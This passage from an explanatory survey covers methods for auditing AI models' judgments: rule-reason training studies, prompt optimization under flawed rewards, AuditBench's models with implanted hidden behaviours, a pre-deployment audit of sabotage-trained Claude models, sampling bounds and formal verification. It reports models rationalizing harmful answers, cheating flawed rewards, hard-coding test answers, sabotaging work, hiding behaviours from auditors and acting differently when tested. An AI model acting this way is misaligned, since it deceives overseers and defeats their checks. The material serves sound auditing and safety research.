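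Baines and colleagues also checked whether models apply rules they have only read about. Every fine-tuning example followed the charter, but none involved two of its seven clauses. A model that had read the charter documents followed those two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that hadn't. The benefit shrank when the documents described the two clauses without giving examples of them. When the researchers trained with reinforcement learning instead of example answers, a reasoning model often discussed the charter's principles and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The setting is artificial and most conditions had a single training run, so the exact figures may not carry over. But a model can evidently explain a reason while its choices depend on something else.

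Khursheed and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions that had the same five rules, including honesty and avoiding harm, but differed in the reasons for following them. The first gave no reason. In the second, the reason was that the constitution assigned the rules. The third derived the other rules from America's interests, for example on the grounds that people around the world won't use American AI unless they trust it. When the researchers asked the models trained on the second and third constitutions to explain a choice, each gave the kind of reason it had learned.

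The reasons made little difference when the researchers applied the training that rewards harmful answers to mathematical versions of requests. All three models learned to give such answers about equally often. They learned more slowly than the original model, reaching a rate of 60% after 60 steps compared with its 82%, but had almost caught up after 120 steps. The rule against harm didn't cause this delay, since a model whose constitution left out that rule was delayed about as much.

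In 92% of the models' harmful answers, the reasoning still referred to their rules but included an argument that the rules didn't cover the request, for instance because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". After the same training, such arguments appeared in only 34% of the original model's harmful answers. Like the loan model, which produced a financial argument to fit a rule about nationality, these models produced reasoning that led to the rewarded answer.

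This is weak evidence against teaching reasons in general. It comes from one fairly small model and one training run per constitution, and loyalty to a country is an odd foundation for honesty. Li and colleagues (2026), cited by Khursheed and colleagues, found that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules to suit themselves. Those models had not gone through the later training that rewards rule-breaking, which may explain the different result.

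A stricter test could remove the reason for a rule, as the lever experiments did with animals. Suppose a model learns to keep medical details confidential because revealing them could harm the patient. An auditor could describe a patient who has already published those details and wants them discussed, and then a detail that isn't medical but would cause the same harm if revealed. A model that acts on the reason should relax the rule in the first case and extend it in the second, while a model with a heuristic about medical details should do neither. Developers may not always want a model to relax the rule, because a model that can be persuaded by a good argument may also be persuaded by a bad one.

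### Lessons written as text first

Another approach is to write a lesson in words before training it into the weights. In prompt optimization, a program rewrites a model's instructions to improve its performance, leaving the weights fixed. One method, GEPA, uses a language model to propose new versions of a prompt and favours those that earn more reward. Since any new strategy must be in the prompt, a person can read what the process has learned.

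Researchers have optimized prompts for three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one task, the reward favoured agreeing with the delusions of users who had trusted the AI's advice and correcting users who had checked it. The optimized prompt included explicit instructions to look through the user's history and confirm or debunk their suspicions accordingly. Models trained by reinforcement learning on the same task very rarely mentioned in their reasoning that they treated the two groups differently. Across the three tasks, most of the prompts that led to frequent cheating described how to cheat. When a language model deleted those instructions, cheating generally fell and performance on the real task improved.

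On two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Some strategies may be hard to put into words. Someone reading the optimized prompt can also miss cheating that the model already does without instructions, since the prompt need not mention it. In a few cases, the instructions left after the deletions still led indirectly to some cheating.

A natural next step is to distil the optimized prompt into the weights. One proposal would replace much of reinforcement learning this way. Developers would search for advice that improves performance on a task, read and correct it, distil it into the model, and then build further advice on top. The full process is still only a proposal, but a simple version has worked. To get the responses with more ethical reasoning in the table above, Kutasov and colleagues added a short instruction to the prompt, for example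 to act openly and oppose deception, and removed it before training. They used only a handful of instructions, all written by people, while the proposal might need thousands, most of them written and optimized by machines.

Distilling harmless advice can still change the weights in harmful ways. Distillation trains the model to reproduce the responses that the advice led to, so it also teaches any habits in those responses that the advice didn't cover. As with other distilled prompts, the model may also learn a narrower rule than the one in the text. The effect also depends on how training uses the text. Kutasov and colleagues kept an instruction to stop at nothing to achieve its goals in the model's prompt during training, but paired it with well-behaved responses. This reduced misaligned behaviour further, although someone who read only the instruction would have predicted the opposite.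 The model may have learned to behave well even when its instructions encourage bad behaviour.

An auditor should therefore read a sample of the responses as well as the advice. The auditor can also compare the distilled model with the original model prompted with the advice, on tasks not used in the distillation. If the two behave differently, the distilled model has learned something other than the advice.

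## Verifying what an audit claims

An audit can support claims of different strengths. The weakest claim is that a policy has a particular judgment, such as Leela's preference for safe moves. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that the method detects judgments that are present and doesn't report ones that are absent. To claim that the audit found every judgment that matters, the auditor must also know how much the method misses. To claim that the policy will act well in cases nobody has tested, the auditor needs either good reason to think those cases resemble the tested ones or a proof that covers them.

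A language model's choices may fit several judgments, and there is rarely an engine to check an audit against. Researchers therefore build test models with an implanted behaviour and see whether auditors who haven't been told what it is can find it.

### From human teams to AuditBench

In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams a language model that had learned to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it did so. Three teams found the hidden objective. An auditing game like this is hard to repeat because people who know the answer can't play again, and a result for one model may not hold for another. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. When continuing a text about the assistant's strange behaviour, the original model revealed something about the biases in 11.4%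 of samples, while the replica almost never did.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant with one of 14 behaviours. The behaviours include flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Each behaviour has four models, one for each combination of two ways of implanting the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess.

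Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents that describe it, for example as the finding of an evaluation. Many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked. To prevent this, the researchers used an automated system to extract confessions from a model playing the same assistant, then had another model rewrite the answers without the admissions. They trained some models only to imitate the rewritten answers, and others with a method called KTO, which also penalized the original confessions and worked better.

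The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the model and in most conditions had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
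| Writing the user's next message, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that someone else has begun, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three, with the agent's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of a standard set of automated tests (Petri) | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's activations. They put the model in situations that its training against confession may not have covered. For example, when the model that favours Anthropic researchers had to write a user's message, the user was often from Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. Using this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the two versions trained only to imitate the rewritten answers, while none of the tools that use activations helped.

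Tools that use activations helped in other cases. One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation only when it discusses specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model, in 8 with a tool that breaks activations into recognizable features, and in 14 with an activation oracle. Having the model continue plain text worked in 15. The success rate for introspection adapters on AuditBench comes from separate runs, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table.

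How a model was trained mattered nearly as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and then trained to imitate the rewritten answers, but in only 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations and then with KTO. On the second group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Having the model continue plain text did best on models trained on documents (over 80%), probably because those models had learned to produce text that describes the behaviour. If a judgment developed in another way, an auditor may have no such text to recover.

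### Good evidence that doesn't help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent by giving the tool's output directly to a language model that guessed the behaviour. Tools that did well in this test did not always help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes.

Agents never used plain text continuation, a useful tool, in two-thirds of the runs that offered it, which is why automatic prompts made such a difference. Agents also spent their time on misleading output, because models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have. Agents that read the automated test results asked the model about a third as many questions as agents that could only chat, and half of them used these questions to pursue ideas from the test results, such as self-preservation.

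The agent also sometimes saw the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For a model that passes coding tests by hard-coding the expected answers, the activations contained features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. In another case, summaries directly described a model that becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation continues, and the agent called this sycophancy. A language model told about the behaviour in advance can easily recognize such evidence, so using one to score a tool makes the tool look more useful than it would be in a real audit. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow with more capable agents.

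AuditBench doesn't measure false accusations. The agent isn't penalized for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right, and every model has something to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included innocent models. It compared three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained to sabotage work at Anthropic with two versions that had no such training. An auditing agent tested all five, and a researcher who didn't know which was which had two hours to study the results.

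The researcher classified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% and each innocent model one below 50%. The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur, although its conversations with the other two contained clear sabotage and explicit statements of intent. This evidence didn't show up in the averages because all five models misbehaved in various ways. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. An auditor who sees only a summary can therefore miss conclusive evidence that the audit has already collected.

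Random guessing would sort all five models correctly one time in 32, so this is modest evidence of the method's accuracy. The saboteurs also had not been trained to hide. An audit that failed here would be unreliable, but one that succeeds may still miss a model that conceals its behaviour or recognizes the test.

### How realistic the test models are

Some test models may not show their supposed behaviour clearly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against two requirements set in advance. A model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to do so more often than the unmodified Qwen3-14B, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Only seven models passed. This is compatible with Sheshadri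 and colleagues' finding that their models show the behaviours more than the original does, because the later test was stricter. But an auditor's failure to find a weak behaviour may be partly due to the test model.

Other test models may be too easy to audit. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that differences between activations before and after fine-tuning reliably revealed what the training had been about in 33 test models. These traces were far stronger than those of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. The paper recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the fine-tuning data. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) cites evidence that such mixing makes interpretability methods less successful, so some of these methods' apparent progress may come from how researchers build test models.

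*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a test model should reliably show the target behaviour and remain about as capable as the original. The paper also reviews whether earlier studies checked that the model's written reasoning and activations still looked natural. According to the paper, Marks and colleagues reported how often their model showed the target behaviour, but not whether it remained as capable or whether its reasoning and activations looked natural.

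A judgment from ordinary training might also be harder to find, because it won't seem strange if most assistants share it. But it might be easier to find if the model wasn't trained to hide it. Leela wasn't trained to hide its caution, which appeared in thousands of puzzles. The AuditBench scores are therefore useful for comparing tools on known kinds of test model, but they don't estimate what share of natural judgments an audit would find.

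### What a clean audit rules out

Suppose half of all models have a hidden problem, and an audit finds it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the probability of a problem is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.42}{0.5 \times 0.42 + 0.5} \approx 30\%.$$

If the audit finds only 22% of problems, as in the hardest AuditBench group, the probability is still about 44%. Repeating the same audit may not help much, because it tends to miss the same things. When the agent could only chat, it identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but excessive deference to users in 17. With the results of the automated tests, it found the animal welfare concern in 37 runs and the deference in 41. An auditor who wants to claim that little remains undiscovered therefore needs methods with different weaknesses, tested on many kinds of problem.

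For one specified kind of failure, random testing gives a more exact answer. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failure in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 clean tests, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A model with a rate just under this limit would still fail almost 1,000 times in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean tests. The calculation assumes that the auditor recognizes every failure. If a grader notices only half of them, the limit after $n$ clean tests doubles from about $3/n$ to about $6/n$.

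The bound applies only to the distribution that the tests came from. KataGo could have played thousands of ordinary games without facing the ring attack, and those games would not have shown how it handles the attack. Two of the saboteur models that Treutlein and colleagues trained committed blatant sabotage in less than 1% of tests on outside users' coding tasks, so an auditor would need examples of work inside Anthropic to measure the risk there. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, even realistic tasks can give the wrong rate. An auditor can't always solve this by searching harder, because cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant behaviour that no efficient test of its outputs will find.

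### Replacing the network with a decision tree

A proof can cover cases that nobody has tested, but neural networks are hard to reason about. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, avoid this by training a decision tree to imitate the network. A decision tree asks a series of simple questions about the situation, such as whether the ball is left of a certain point, and ends in an action. Their method, VIPER, uses the network's choices and an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. It works as follows:

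1. The network plays several games, and the program records each state with the action the network chose.
2. The program gives each state the weight $V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$, where $V(s)$ is the reward expected if the network keeps playing. This is the most that one bad action could cost.
3. It draws a training set from the records, choosing states in proportion to their weights, and fits a tree to the network's choices.
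4. The tree plays the next games and may reach states that the network would have avoided. The program records what the network would do in those states and fits a new tree to all the records so far.
5. After many rounds, the program keeps the tree that performs best.

The weights make the tree accurate in states where mistakes do the most harm. In the Atari game Pong, a wrong move matters little when the ball is far away but can lose the point when the ball is about to pass the paddle. If the worst move reduces the expected reward by 0.01 in one state and by 1 in another, the second state appears 100 times as often in the training set. VIPER produced a tree that played Pong with a perfect score using 769 nodes, compared with 7,967 nodes without the weights.

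Bastani and colleagues couldn't prove that this tree always wins, because they had no exact description of how Atari Pong works. So they built a simpler game in which a ball bounces around a box and a paddle guards the bottom. A network played this game perfectly in tests, and VIPER reduced it to a tree of 31 nodes that also played perfectly. The researchers then tried to prove that whenever the ball starts in the upper half of the box, it returns there within 40 steps. If that is true, the same argument applies each time the ball returns, so the paddle never misses.

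Within each region of positions and speeds, the tree chooses one action and the ball moves according to a linear formula. A program called a solver can therefore search all starting states at once, even though there are infinitely many. It found one that broke the rule. When the ball started near the edge, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss. The researchers added a question at the top of the tree that led to a safer action there, and the solver then proved that no failures remained. Each check took under five seconds.

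This proof covers only the repaired tree, not the network. The failure the solver found did not affect the network, but Bastani and colleagues note that they had no way of knowing whether others did. They had averaged the network's score over 50 games, and by the sampling bound, 50 clean games are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%. The guarantee holds only if the tree is used instead of the network and the ball moves as the proof assumes. For a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the researchers proved safety only for the first ten time steps and with a simplified formula for the motion.

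"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" also proves a theorem that limits how much worse an imitator can perform than the network. The theorem covers a more general version of the method and relies on the training problem being convex. Training decision trees is not a convex problem, so VIPER, which uses them, follows the same idea without that guarantee. Even where the theorem applies, it limits only the average loss of reward, so the imitator may still choose differently from the network in some states.

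Larger tasks need larger trees. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, while the network scored 4,189. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best balance between size and performance, so some of these nodes may be unnecessary. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes a more basic limit, that the tree performs poorly when no tree approximates the network well. Even for Atari Pong, the tree needed the ball's position and speed as numbers instead of the screen image. A language model's input has no similarly short list of quantities for a tree to test.

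### Programs written by language models

A program can store a policy more flexibly than a tree can. In *Program Distillation*, Zheng, Ren and He (2026) had language models write programs for 27 control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft or navigating a grid. The language model starts with a simple program, proposes a change and receives the new version's score. If the score improves, the new version replaces the old one. The final program runs without the language model and is tested from new random starting conditions.

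On a scale from 0 to 1, the initial programs averaged 0.204, and programs from the best of ten language models averaged 0.728. Neural policies trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, averaged 0.656. The comparison somewhat favors the programs, since their score comes from the best of the ten models, while PPO had one training run of at most a million steps per task. Still, a readable program can evidently compete with a network on tasks of this size.

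An auditor could read such a program and might be able to prove that it is safe if the rules of the task are known. Zheng and colleagues report only test scores, so the sampling bound and its limits apply here too. The program contains a strategy that the language model wrote for one task, not the model's own policy. An auditor who proved that a landing program never crashes would therefore learn nothing about how the language model weighs risks when it gives advice.

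### Proofs about the network itself

Some tools, called neural network verifiers, reason about the network directly. A common target is robustness, which means that small changes to an input can't change the choice. For a policy $\pi$ and a starting state $s_0$, the verifier tries to prove that

$$\pi(s) = \pi(s_0) \quad\text{for every } s \text{ with } \max_i |s_i - (s_0)_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues tried this on a Pong network with seven inputs, using a leading verifier called Reluplex. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for each of four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Verifying their tree took less than 3 seconds per state. Verifiers have since become much faster, but each result still covers only one small neighbourhood of inputs. It doesn't show that the policy's choice at the centre is right, or what the policy does elsewhere. Language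 models are harder still to verify this way, because two prompts that mean the same thing can be far apart when represented as numbers.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove a minimum accuracy over all inputs. They trained small one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found from the weights that the network gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the one just below it, then copies whatever it attends to most. They used this explanation to write proofs that need far less computation than running the network on all 16.8 million inputs. The table gives averages over 151 trained networks.

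| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | $2^{47}$ |
| Check attention and copying separately | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |

The second proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers and assumes the least favourable order. It needs about four million times less computation than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third proof is even faster but guarantees a much lower accuracy, although the networks are just as accurate.

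The loss comes from parts of the network that the explanation leaves out, because a proof must allow for the most harm they could do. Suppose ten unexplained parts can each shift a score by up to 1 in either direction. If the shifts are random, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 3, but without information about how they combine, a proof must allow for 10. Gross and colleagues identify the accumulation of such errors as a key obstacle, and it should get worse in networks with more layers.

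A good guarantee from a short proof is also evidence that the explanation is right. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using proofs to test explanations in this way, and lists later work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). This test is much stricter than checking a natural language autoencoder for accurate reconstruction, where false descriptions can still score well. But the explanation has to be precise enough to calculate with, and the proof needs an exact definition of a correct answer. Such a definition exists for finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has written one for giving the right weight to risks to third parties.
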